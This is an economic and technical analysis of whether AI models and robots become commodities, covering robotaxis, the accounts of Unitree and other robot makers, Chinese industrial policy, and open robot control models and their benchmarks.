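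In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers deploy cheap AI, record what happens and use the data to improve their models. China has an enormous number of factories, many already full of connected sensors. The Chinese government subsidises the use of AI, and since 2023 its accounting standards have let companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets.

Small specialised models link the two loops. A factory can spot defective parts without the best language model by training a small open model further on pictures from the production line and running it on a cheap chip beside the machines. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as leading ones. Training them takes few advanced chips, so American export controls hardly affect this work. If Luong is right, the controls slow the digital loop but barely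 affect the physical one.

There is much less evidence for the physical loop, in which data from a workplace produces a better model that then spreads to more workplaces. In one Guangdong factory, AI using data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, cut repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. However, pictures of defective parts won't teach a robot to lift a box. Shanghai AI Lab turned a small Qwen model into a robot control model called InternVLA-M1. Both cases show that cheap models are useful in the physical world, but neither shows the loop that would make the advantage grow.

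Luong acknowledges several obstacles. Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Chinese law restricts sharing personal data, and well-labelled data seems scarce. Downloads had also not clearly led to use. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data on China was less reliable.

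Fragmentation is a serious problem for the theory, because records kept separately by a thousand factories don't form one large dataset. In response, the government is promoting shared datasets and data-sharing platforms, and the robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training data. Sharing may well help China as a country, but AgiBot gets no advantage over its Chinese competitors from data they can all download, and foreign competitors can probably download it too. *Two Loops* is about which country leads in industrial AI, and it could be entirely right even if no Chinese robot maker earned a good profit.

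### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have tested these advantages for longer than any other general-purpose robot. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla started its service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each carrying an employee, and ran its first cars without one on 22 January 2026. Tesla therefore reached this stage more than five years after Waymo, whereas open-weight language models trail closed ones by about four months.

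The fleet figures in the table come from *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) and from Kothari. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives the weekly miles and Waymo's total. Waymo's crash rate comes from its California filings, as analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla's total and crash rate follow from the federal crash reports and mileage in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

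| 2026 | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | about 4,000 (October) | over 1,300 (December) |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (spring average) | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) |
| Total driverless miles | 271 million (to June) | nearly 2 million (to September) |
| Crashes per million driverless miles | 6.0 (California, third quarter) | about 12 (January to September) |

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but it didn't say whether that included miles with an employee in the car. To drive all 10 million without an employee, its taxis would have had to average about 900,000 miles a week from October.

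The crash rates are only roughly comparable, because the companies drive in different cities and California counts any contact, however minor. California's rule probably makes Waymo look worse than the federal count would. Tesla's figure is based on 24 crashes, so its true rate could be between 8 and 18 per million miles.

Tesla seems to be improving, even though its crashes rose from 3 a month in early summer to 9 in August and 6 in September. Motorhead, a critic of the company, points to that rise, but Tesla was driving much more by then. It had reported 380,000 driverless miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), and its total reached 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla therefore had about 18 crashes in its first million miles and 6 in the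 next million, nearly all of which it drove in September. If no September reports are missing, the crash rate fell by about two-thirds, as we would expect from the deployment loop.

Waymo's record is also good but uneven. By its own analysis, Waymo (2026) had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 220 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a smaller reduction in crashes of all kinds, and Austin was apparently an exception, so reliability may not carry over equally well to every city. In California, Waymo's collisions per mile fell by about 40% between the second and third quarters, but its cars needed help from remote staff as often as before, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. New areas and a gradual return to freeways after a two-month pause may have hidden some progress toward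 independence.

Waymo leads Tesla in self-driving despite having far less driving data. By the end of 2025, Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, roughly 40 times Waymo's driverless total. Waymo says miles with a human ready to take over can't replace miles without one. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, quotes Waymo calling Tesla's route, improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver, a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in saying so, and the companies differ in more than their data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls using several types of sensor indispensable, and its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla relies on cameras. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026),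 Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo's lead may therefore owe as much to sensors and careful testing as to its driving data.

The lead is also getting smaller. Waymo had driven over 100 times as many driverless miles as Tesla in total, but only about seven times as many each week. In Austin, Tesla's best week in October (438,000 miles) exceeded Waymo's spring average (406,000), though Waymo may have grown since. In China, where Waymo doesn't operate, Baidu had none of Waymo's data and reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, a target that required doubling its fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

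Waymo still appears to lose a lot of money six years after it opened to the public. Alphabet reports it as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown, but Waymo also raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Anthropic, whose lead over open models is only a few months, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and nearly broke even.

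Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, up from 41% in the spring, and they drove 18% more miles for 3% fewer rides. Driving data won't do much to reduce those empty miles. Waymo needs more passengers near its cars, and if it attracts them by cutting fares, they will get some of the benefit of its lead. Its owner, Alphabet, can afford to wait because it made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter, mostly from other businesses. Tesla can fund its taxis from its car business and doesn't publish their profit or loss separately. A start-up that makes robots has no such income and could run out of money before its data is worth anything.

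Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, about four times the valuation Moonshot was reportedly seeking after Kimi K3. They clearly expect a lead in the physical world to be worth a lot eventually. But Waymo buys vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and fits them with its own sensors and computers. If its robotaxis become very profitable, most of the profit will go to Waymo, which has the software, the safety record and the passengers, while Zeekr will earn only what it makes from selling the vans.

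## Prices and profits of robot makers

If profit is moving to robots, Unitree's accounts should show it early. The Hangzhou company says it shipped more humanoid robots in 2025 than anyone else, and it also makes four-legged robots about the size of a dog. Its accounts are public because it listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026.

### Unitree's accounts

The table comes from Unitree's prospectus of May 2026. A dollar was worth about 6.7 yuan in October 2026. Adjusted profit leaves out one-off items, mainly a non-cash charge in 2025 of 349 million yuan for employee shares.

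| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price of a humanoid (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Gross margin on humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Four-legged robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Gross margin on four-legged robots | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Net profit (million yuan) | −11 | 95 | 278 |
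| Adjusted net profit (million yuan) | −18 | 78 | 591 |

Unitree's adjusted profit of 35% of revenue is very high for a manufacturer, but its gross profit per humanoid fell from 180,000 yuan in 2024 to 105,000 in 2025. The average price fell by 94,000 yuan, while the average production cost fell by only 19,000, from about 80,000 to 61,000. Total profit rose because Unitree sold nearly 13 times as many humanoids.

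Part of the fall in price came from customers buying a cheaper model. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, is as tall as an adult, while the G1, released in May 2024, is smaller and cheaper. But Unitree also cut its prices in 2025, citing growing competition as one reason. Margins on its four-legged robots did not fall, even though their average price dropped by 21% in two years, because costs fell faster and customers bought more of the expensive industrial models.

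The starting list price of Unitree's G1 humanoid has fallen from 99,000 yuan in 2024 to 85,000 now. The R1 Air, an even smaller humanoid, starts at 29,900 yuan, or about $4,300, while comparable foreign robots cost between $30,000 and over $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. Noetix, a Beijing start-up, announced a child-sized humanoid for 9,998 yuan in October 2025.

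Unitree's profits fell in 2026 even though its sales kept growing. In the third quarter, revenue rose 70% to 665 million yuan and net profit fell 17% to 113 million, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The net margin was 17%, half the year-earlier figure. Research spending rose 250%, mostly for AI models and the computing to train them. Over the first nine months, adjusted profit fell 19% to 349 million yuan and operating cash flow fell 55%, DoNews reported.

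Higher research spending doesn't fully explain the fall in adjusted profit. In those nine months, Unitree spent about 173 million yuan more on research than a year earlier. It also spent 154 million more on selling, according to figures in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026). Revenue grew by about 650 million yuan, which at a gross margin of 60% would have added 390 million yuan of gross profit, enough to cover both increases. Adjusted profit still fell by 81 million, so either the gross margin shrank or other costs grew a lot. 胡 reports that the prices of some humanoids are still falling.

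### Other robot makers

Most of Unitree's competitors lose money. The prospectus compares Unitree with four other Chinese companies. UBTech and Leju make humanoids, Deep Robotics makes four-legged robots, and Dobot makes arms that work beside people.

| 2025 | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin | Adjusted net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech | 2,001 | 38% | −36% |
| Unitree | 1,699 | 60% | 35% |
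| Dobot | 493 | 46% | −25% |
| Deep Robotics | 337 | 53% | 4% |
| Leju | 258 | 41% | −30% |

Together these companies had revenue of 4.8 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 310 million yuan. Unitree was profitable partly because it spent only 8.5% of its revenue on research, while the other four averaged 25%. At their rate, it would have spent another 275 million yuan, nearly half its adjusted profit. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending 19% of its revenue on research.

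UBTech sells larger and more expensive humanoids than Unitree, mainly for industrial work. In 2025 it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for about 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). It lost 790 million yuan that year, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"*. UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year sales of 921 full-size humanoids for 590 million yuan. Revenue per robot, including services, was therefore about 641,000 yuan, down 16% from 2025.

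UBTech's gross margin nevertheless rose to 44.7%, because humanoids have higher margins than its other products, such as cat litter boxes and lawnmowers. Its gross profit of 567 million yuan didn't cover the 690 million it spent on research, selling and administration, and it lost 339 million in the half-year. The loss was 23% smaller than a year earlier, while revenue doubled. If UBTech's sales keep doubling and its margin holds, it could become profitable fairly soon.

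Makers of ordinary industrial robots had mixed results. Dobot's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that revenue doubled and the gross margin stayed at 47%. Robotphoenix, a smaller company, reported a gross margin of 24% and a loss in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

Fanuc, an established Japanese robot maker whose arms are used in car factories around the world, had sales of ¥797 billion and an operating profit of ¥159 billion in the year to March 2025, a margin of 20%. Those figures include controllers for machine tools, where Fanuc has long been a leader, so the margin on robots alone may be lower. Its customers pay for arms that run for years without stopping a production line and that Fanuc will still repair decades later.

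The long-established robotics division of the Swiss company ABB had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024 and an operating margin of about 12%. In October 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy it for $5.4 billion, or 2.3 times its annual revenue. A year later Unitree's shares traded at 666 yuan, valuing the company at about $40 billion, or 115 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. Investors who paid that price expect Unitree to become many times larger than ABB's robotics division and to keep higher margins than the division has ever had.

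### Who buys humanoids

Unitree's high margins come from customers who don't need the robot to do a job. Caixin reported in October 2026 that its humanoids mainly go to research and commercial shows, and that factories have not yet put them to work on a large scale. The prospectus names universities, research institutes and technology companies as typical customers. A laboratory wants a robot it can program and that survives falls, and it will pay for one even if the robot can't earn back its price.

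Shows are a less dependable market. Unitree's humanoids danced in January 2025 on the Spring Festival gala, China's most-watched television programme, and firms started renting them out for events. According to the prospectus, robot makers could enter a price war if rental demand cools. A firm that has bought ten robots to rent out doesn't need ten more the next year, and it may sell the old ones cheaply.

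State-backed buyers matter most for UBTech. In November 2025, for example, it announced a 159-million-yuan order for a centre in Zigong that would record movement data. Another order, worth 264 million yuan, was for a project in Guangxi that included guiding travellers at the border with Vietnam. UBTech has also started a programme of data-collection centres with 28 institutions, many of them presumably colleges. Data from such centres might eventually make robots useful in factories, but the centres' purchases aren't evidence that robots are already useful there.

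Some of UBTech's customers also pay late, or UBTech expects them to. According to Unitree's prospectus, at the end of 2025 UBTech had set aside 29% of what its customers owed it in case they didn't pay, compared with 5% at Unitree. In the first half of 2026 UBTech set aside another 91 million yuan, which it attributed to a change in how it estimates such losses.

There is much less evidence of routine factory work. UBTech lists moving boxes, sorting parcels and loading machines among its humanoids' jobs, but it describes much of this as validation. In the laboratory, its robots succeed in 75% of attempts at loading and unloading. UBTech names Foxconn and Honda among customers for its logistics robots, but it earned nothing from humanoids in logistics in the half-year, so those customers presumably bought other machines. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says humanoids are at an early stage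 and companies are trying them in pilot projects, according to 胡.

A factory will judge a humanoid by how much money it saves. Suppose a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and a robot costs 641,000 yuan, UBTech's average price. If the robot replaces one worker, it takes 6.4 years to pay for itself, not counting electricity and repairs, and it may wear out first. If it works two shifts and replaces two workers, it takes 3.2 years, which some factories would accept. If it works two shifts but does only half as much per shift as a person, it again takes 6.4 years. Humanoids therefore have to become cheaper or better before factories buy them in large numbers, and research customers alone can't support 150 makers.

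### What a humanoid costs to make

Materials accounted for 82% of Unitree's production cost in 2025, labour for 8% and factory overheads for 10%. These figures include its four-legged robots. The table breaks down its material purchases by type. The last column applies those shares to the average humanoid's production cost of 61,000 yuan. These estimates are rough because materials make up a larger share of the cost of a humanoid than of a four-legged robot.

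| Material | Share of purchases | Rough cost per humanoid (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical parts (machined, cast and plastic parts, fasteners) | 51% | 25,000 |
| Electronics (chips, circuit boards, sensors' components) | 22% | 11,000 |
| Electrical parts (batteries, wiring, lights) | 22% | 11,000 |
| Packaging and other materials | 5% | 2,000 |

Many of the mechanical parts go into the joints. Each joint contains a motor, gears that turn the motor's speed into force, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and control electronics. Unitree designs and assembles its own joints and uses similar ones in its humanoids and four-legged robots, so a part developed for a robot dog can also lower the cost of a humanoid. Wang presents this as the key to controlling costs (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*).

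Unitree's factory isn't hard to copy, although its robot design may be. At the end of 2025, all of the company's production machinery had a book value of 11 million yuan, about $1.6 million. That year, the company used it to make 5,716 humanoids and 26,032 four-legged robots in rented buildings, mostly by hand and with many contract workers. Its five largest suppliers provided only 23% of its materials, and it keeps several suppliers for each type. A competitor with a good design could probably buy similar parts and start assembling robots within months.

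This weakens one of the best arguments for robot makers, that their robots take years to copy because rivals must also copy the factories. The argument may become stronger again if makers automate, because a company that builds a million robots a year will need specialized machinery. Unitree is spending part of the money from its share sale on a new factory.

### Hard to build, but still a commodity

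Even if robots were very hard to build, their makers could still end up competing on price if customers saw no difference between their products. Memory chips are among the hardest products to make, and only a few companies can make them. But a computer maker can use chips from any of those companies, so prices collapse whenever the chipmakers build too many factories.

Suppose five companies make similar humanoids. Each can build 20,000 a year, spends 1 billion yuan a year on its factory and research, and pays 60,000 yuan for the materials and labour in each robot. A company that sells all 20,000 breaks even at a price of 110,000 yuan. If customers want only 70,000 robots a year in total, some companies will have spare capacity. Those companies gain from any sale above 60,000 yuan, because the factory and research cost the same either way, so the companies undercut each other.

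| Price (yuan) | Robots sold per company | Profit per company (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 110,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 110,000 | 14,000 | −300 |
| 80,000 | 14,000 | −720 |

Model developers face the same problem, with the cost of training in place of the cost of a factory. Robot makers are somewhat better off because materials make up a large part of a robot's price, which limits how far the price can fall. But unlike model developers, they can be left with unsold stock that loses value as better robots come out.

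A company avoids this only if its robots do something the others can't, or if it can build them for less. If one of the five could build a robot for 40,000 yuan instead of 60,000, it would still lose money at a price of 80,000, but far less than its competitors, and it might outlast them. This seems to be Unitree's plan. It cut prices in 2025 while its gross margin was above 60%, and said the cuts were a way to strengthen its position.

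Two research firms found that AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, shipped more humanoids than Unitree, the previous market leader, in the first half of 2026. AgiBot's quick rise suggests that robots don't take many years to copy.

### Chinese industrial policy

China's industry ministry published a plan for humanoid robots in 2023 that called for mass production by 2025 and a world-class industry by 2027. Cities and provinces then set up their own investment funds, training centres and subsidies, each hoping to be home to the next large robot company. One of Unitree's shareholders is a Beijing fund set up to develop the robot industry.

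Unitree gets fairly little direct government support. In 2025 it received 18 million yuan in grants and saved another 104 million through tax breaks, together about 7% of its revenue. It would have made a good profit without this support. Government policy probably helped Unitree more by increasing the number of customers and suppliers. When many companies make motors and gears for robots, competition lowers the price of parts for every robot maker.

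But every maker can buy the same cheap parts, so customers get the saving if the makers compete on price. Local government support also brings in new makers and keeps weak ones in business, because city officials don't want a company to close after the city has invested in it. In the example of the five companies, prices would recover if one or two left the market, but none of them has to leave if local governments cover their losses.

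In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies and that the number was still growing. Over half were start-ups or came from other industries. Li warned against letting very similar products flood the market and squeeze out research. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Even if Chinese companies had made all of them, the average would have been fewer than 90 per company.

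Competition seems to have grown since then. Unitree warns in its prospectus that carmakers and consumer electronics companies with more money and manufacturing experience are entering the market. Unitree was one of the few profitable Chinese humanoid makers in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half*.

Solar panels are a worrying precedent for investors in robot makers. After years of state support, China had far more panel factories than the world needed, and Longi, one of the largest makers, lost 8.6 billion yuan in 2024. CATL, the largest maker of batteries for electric cars, had similar support but made a profit of 50.7 billion yuan that year, 14% of its revenue. Carmakers can't easily change battery supplier because they design a car around a particular battery and have to test it for safety, whereas one company's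 solar panel can replace another's on almost any roof. Makers of humanoids could end up like Longi or like CATL, depending on how much work a factory has to redo when it changes robots.

### iRobot and DJI

Three roboticists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded iRobot, which led an earlier robot market, in 1990. The company launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and sold tens of millions of robots. Its revenue peaked at $1.56 billion in 2021 and fell to $682 million by 2024. Over four years its gross margin fell from 47% to 21%. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022 but gave up in January 2024 because European regulators objected. On 14 December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy, and Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots, took it over.

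DJI, a Shenzhen company, started by making flight controllers for model helicopters. In 2013 it launched the Phantom, a drone that beginners could fly, and it has dominated the consumer drone market ever since, with an estimated share of 70% or more. Its American competitor 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016, and the camera company GoPro left the market in 2018. DJI is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so its market share is much better documented than its profits.

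Both companies had a head start, a famous brand and more machines in use than anyone else. Chinese competitors such as Roborock still overtook iRobot, whose robots had mapped millions of homes and which should therefore have gained the most from the deployment loop. The competitors' robots navigated with lasers, which worked in the dark and were faster than the cameras iRobot relied on for years. They also added mops and docks that emptied and washed the robot. By the time iRobot offered similar features, competitors were selling better machines for less.

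DJI and iRobot differ most clearly in who made their products. DJI designs its own flight controllers, cameras, stabilisers and radio links, builds its own drones and is close to its suppliers in Shenzhen. It could release a better drone every year or so and cut the price of the old one, which left competitors with expensive stock. iRobot left manufacturing to contractors, one of which ended up owning the company. In 2025, American tariffs on goods from Vietnam, where iRobot had moved much of its production, raised its costs further.

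Drones and robot vacuums also differ in how much a failure matters. A drone that loses its radio link or its balance crashes, so customers paid for a machine whose parts worked well together, while a vacuum that gets stuck under a sofa is only annoying. Once robot vacuums were good enough for most homes, dozens of companies built them from parts that anyone could buy, as Christensen's theory would predict.

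Unitree resembles DJI more than iRobot. It makes its own joints, releases new models quickly and cuts prices before competitors force it to. But unlike DJI, Unitree has 150 competitors in its own country, several of them with the same suppliers and the backing of a local government. DJI's lead in hardware also didn't protect it from politics. In December 2025 American regulators stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which closed much of DJI's largest foreign market to its future products. Similar restrictions could also hurt Unitree, which made 44% of its sales abroad in 2025.

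### Tesla, Figure and other American makers

American makers have high valuations and ambitious targets, but have reported few deliveries. Tesla has the most money and factory space. In early 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year, but Tesla fell far short. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing significant work in Tesla's factories. On the same call, he announced that Tesla would stop making two car models and use the space for a line that could eventually build a million robots a year. According to Unitree's prospectus, Tesla had announced small-scale trial production of the third version of Optimus by May.

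Figure, a Californian start-up, reached a valuation of $39 billion in September 2025, close to Unitree's value a year later. Figure's best evidence of useful work is a trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina. Over about 11 months, its robots ran for 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or 72 an hour, and helped build 30,000 cars. The robots did real production work, but only one task at one site. Figure is private and doesn't publish its revenue.

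The table separates what the companies had done from what they or their investors hoped for. The dates matter because these companies often change their plans.

| Company | Work or deliveries reported | Target or valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | No sales to outside customers by January 2026; trial production by May | Eventually a million robots a year; public sales by the end of 2027 |
| Figure | One long factory trial, reported in November 2025 | $39 billion valuation (September 2025) |
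| Agility Robotics | Over 100,000 boxes moved at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025 | No comparable target |
| Apptronik | Trials with companies including Mercedes-Benz | About $5 billion valuation (February 2026) |
| Boston Dynamics | First production robots promised to Hyundai and Google DeepMind in 2026 | A factory for 30,000 robots a year by 2028 |

Agility's robots have done paid warehouse work since 2024, so they are better evidence of demand than most Chinese sales, though there are far fewer of them. A hundred thousand boxes is still a small number, since one person moving 200 an hour would move that many in about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work.

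Boston Dynamics has an advantage over the start-ups because its owner, the carmaker Hyundai, can buy its robots and use them in its own factories. Tesla also plans to use its own robots in its factories. A carmaker could profit from cheaper production this way even if it never sold a robot to anyone else. But that profit would appear in its car business, and other carmakers could get the same benefit by buying robots from another company.

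Musk has suggested that Optimus could eventually sell for $20,000 to $30,000. Unitree spent an average of about $9,000 to make each of its humanoids in 2025, though they are smaller than Optimus and have done little factory work. Tesla would find it hard to earn much at Musk's suggested price in a market open to Chinese robots. If the United States restricted Chinese humanoids as it has restricted Chinese drones, American makers could charge their customers at home more.

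## Whether the software that runs robots becomes a commodity too

Robot makers need software as well as motors and gears. Unitree's research spending more than tripled in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of AI models. If good robot software stays scarce, its owners could take the profit that robot makers hope for. If it becomes free, robot makers save money but lose one of the few things that might distinguish their machines from competitors'.

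### How a robot control model works

Developers of robot control models usually start from somebody else's work. They take a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text and can answer questions about a photograph, and train it further on recorded movements. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. It turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's current joint positions into a short sequence of motor commands:

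(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₕ) = *f*(images, instruction, joint positions)

Physical Intelligence's π0 produces 50 commands at a time, so on a robot that carries out 50 commands a second, the model has to run only once or twice a second.

Motor commands are exact numbers, and π0 learns to produce them by a method called flow matching. During training, the developer mixes each recorded movement with random numbers, and the model learns how to get from the mixture back to the movement:

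mixture = *s* × recorded + (1 − *s*) × random

direction to learn = recorded − random

Here *s* runs from 0 (all random) to 1 (all recorded). If the recorded joint angle is 30°, the random number is 10° and *s* is 0.5, the model receives 20° and learns to raise it by 20° per unit of *s*. When the robot is working, the model starts from random numbers and corrects the whole sequence in about ten small steps.

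Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes how the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its model in three stages. Meituan used 147 million examples of pictures with text and 15,060 hours of movements from 12 kinds of robot. The model first learned movements as tokens, much as a language model learns words. It then learned to produce continuous motor commands through flow matching. In the last stage it practised on real robots, and people took over when it went wrong. Meituan kept the model's mistakes and the human corrections, so the model learned what to avoid as well as what to do.

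This process starts with a general model. Shanghai AI Lab built InternVLA-M1 from a small Qwen model, which it first trained to find the right object or spot in an image. It then added a part that learned how to move the arm there. DeepCybo's 8-billion-weight PhysBrain 1.5 also builds on a Qwen model, according to Le Fil Robotique's *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks* (2026). These developers got their models' knowledge of objects and words for free, as Cursor did when it built on Kimi.

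Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, thinks this is the wrong starting point. In a talk summarised in *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026), Fan said such models are good at "knowledge and nouns" but weaker on physics and actions. He prefers world action models, which are developed from video generators and predict the next few seconds of video together with the robot's movements. They can therefore learn from ordinary video of people using their hands.

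Nvidia's GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, works this way. Its training data included 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours recorded with hand-held grippers and only 23,500 hours of people steering robots, according to 易玉琴 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("Nvidia's summer, winter for robot-model companies?"). In a controlled comparison, adding more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

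If Fan is right, cheap language models matter less to robot makers than proponents of the argument assume, because a lower price for Claude or Kimi doesn't make it cheaper to train a control model that starts from video.

### Open releases

Physical Intelligence published π0's weights in February 2025 and later those of its successor, π0.5. Nvidia published its first GR00T model in March 2025 and several more since. Chinese companies followed, including the phone and car maker Xiaomi in August 2026, as TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports. Nvidia has also published 100,000 hours of its human video and planned to release GR00T 2's weights in December.

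Runway, an American company known for video generation, released the weights of Praxis-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) says open weights let hardware developers run, inspect and adapt the model on their own terms. It also lists the Nvidia chips that can run the model, from data-centre processors to one small enough to fit inside a robot.

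Nvidia, Xiaomi and Runway all have other products to sell, so they can afford to give robot models away. For a couple of years, no open model came close to OpenAI's best ones, but companies that sell closed robot control models have had to compete with free models almost from the beginning.

Anyone can build on these releases. An outside team trained π0.5 for narrow jobs, such as sealing a water bottle and putting a battery into a computer mouse, and published the results as a collection, *RSS 2026 Post-Training pi0.5 Models*. *Robot Agent* (Devin, 2026) combines π0.5 with a language model from MiniMax, which breaks an instruction into steps while π0.5 moves the arm. A robot maker could build a similar system without paying for either model.

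### Open and closed models on shared tests

The most useful public comparison is RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks in which a robot arm mostly picks up objects and puts them elsewhere. The table gives selected success rates from Nvidia's leaderboard in early December 2026. An agent here is a language model that controls the arm by writing code or calling tools.

| Model | Type | All tasks | Most complex tasks |
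|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agent, open | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World action, open | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action, open | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Vision-language-action, open | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| π0 | Vision-language-action, open | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Open control models have improved from π0's 5% to Praxis-1's 46% in the 21 months between their releases. But the ranking can't show how far ahead closed models are, because it omits Google's Gemini Robotics, probably the best-known of them.

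Leads on this test have been short. In June, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano ranked first and π0.5 second, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* By December, they ranked eleventh and fifteenth of 21. The June article noted that π0.5 was holding up well compared with old language models and attributed this to its tens of thousands of hours of robot data. That advantage seems to have lasted a little over a year.

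Simulations can mislead, because real objects slip, bend and catch the light. Nvidia says RoboLab's ranking agrees closely with that of RoboArena, which uses real robot arms. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and compared two models at a time. More than 600 comparisons of seven models produced a more accurate ranking than a fixed set of tasks did. Since then, some teams that volunteered to judge other models for RoboArena didn't finish their assigned comparisons.

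On another test, RoboChallenge's Table30, a model called DM0 succeeded 37.3% of the time in February 2026, compared with 17.7% for π0.5 and 9% for π0, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. Again, π0.5 clearly beat π0, and a newer model had overtaken π0.5.

None of the control models in the table would be much use in a factory without more training, so the practical question is how much they need.

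### Retraining for a new robot

When Physical Intelligence released π0, it said that 1 to 20 hours of recordings had been enough to adapt the model to various tasks. Runway's partners have since adapted Praxis-1 to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. Runway also fine-tuned Praxis-1 for a Google robot that was not in its training data. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts, compared with 52.4% for the model Google originally built for that robot.

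GR00T 2 apparently needs even less data. Nvidia tried it on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, and it succeeded 40% of the time. After five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of recording, it succeeded 95% of the time. It still needs some general movement data from each new type of robot to learn how that robot moves.

At that rate, a factory whose robots do 200 different tasks could record the demonstrations for a new control model in under ten hours. Testing the robots and making them reliable would take much longer, but the need to record demonstrations would hardly stop a customer from switching models. If the recordings also work on another maker's robot, as Nvidia's results suggest, they won't stop customers from switching robots either. In one test, an arm assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after learning only from people using a hand-held gripper.

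### General models as robot users

Anthropic's experiments show why a robot might need its own control model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (July 2026) gave general models several ways to control robots. When the models had to direct each movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. None could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

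These results overstate how well the models could control a robot in real time, because the simulator paused while they computed each command. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

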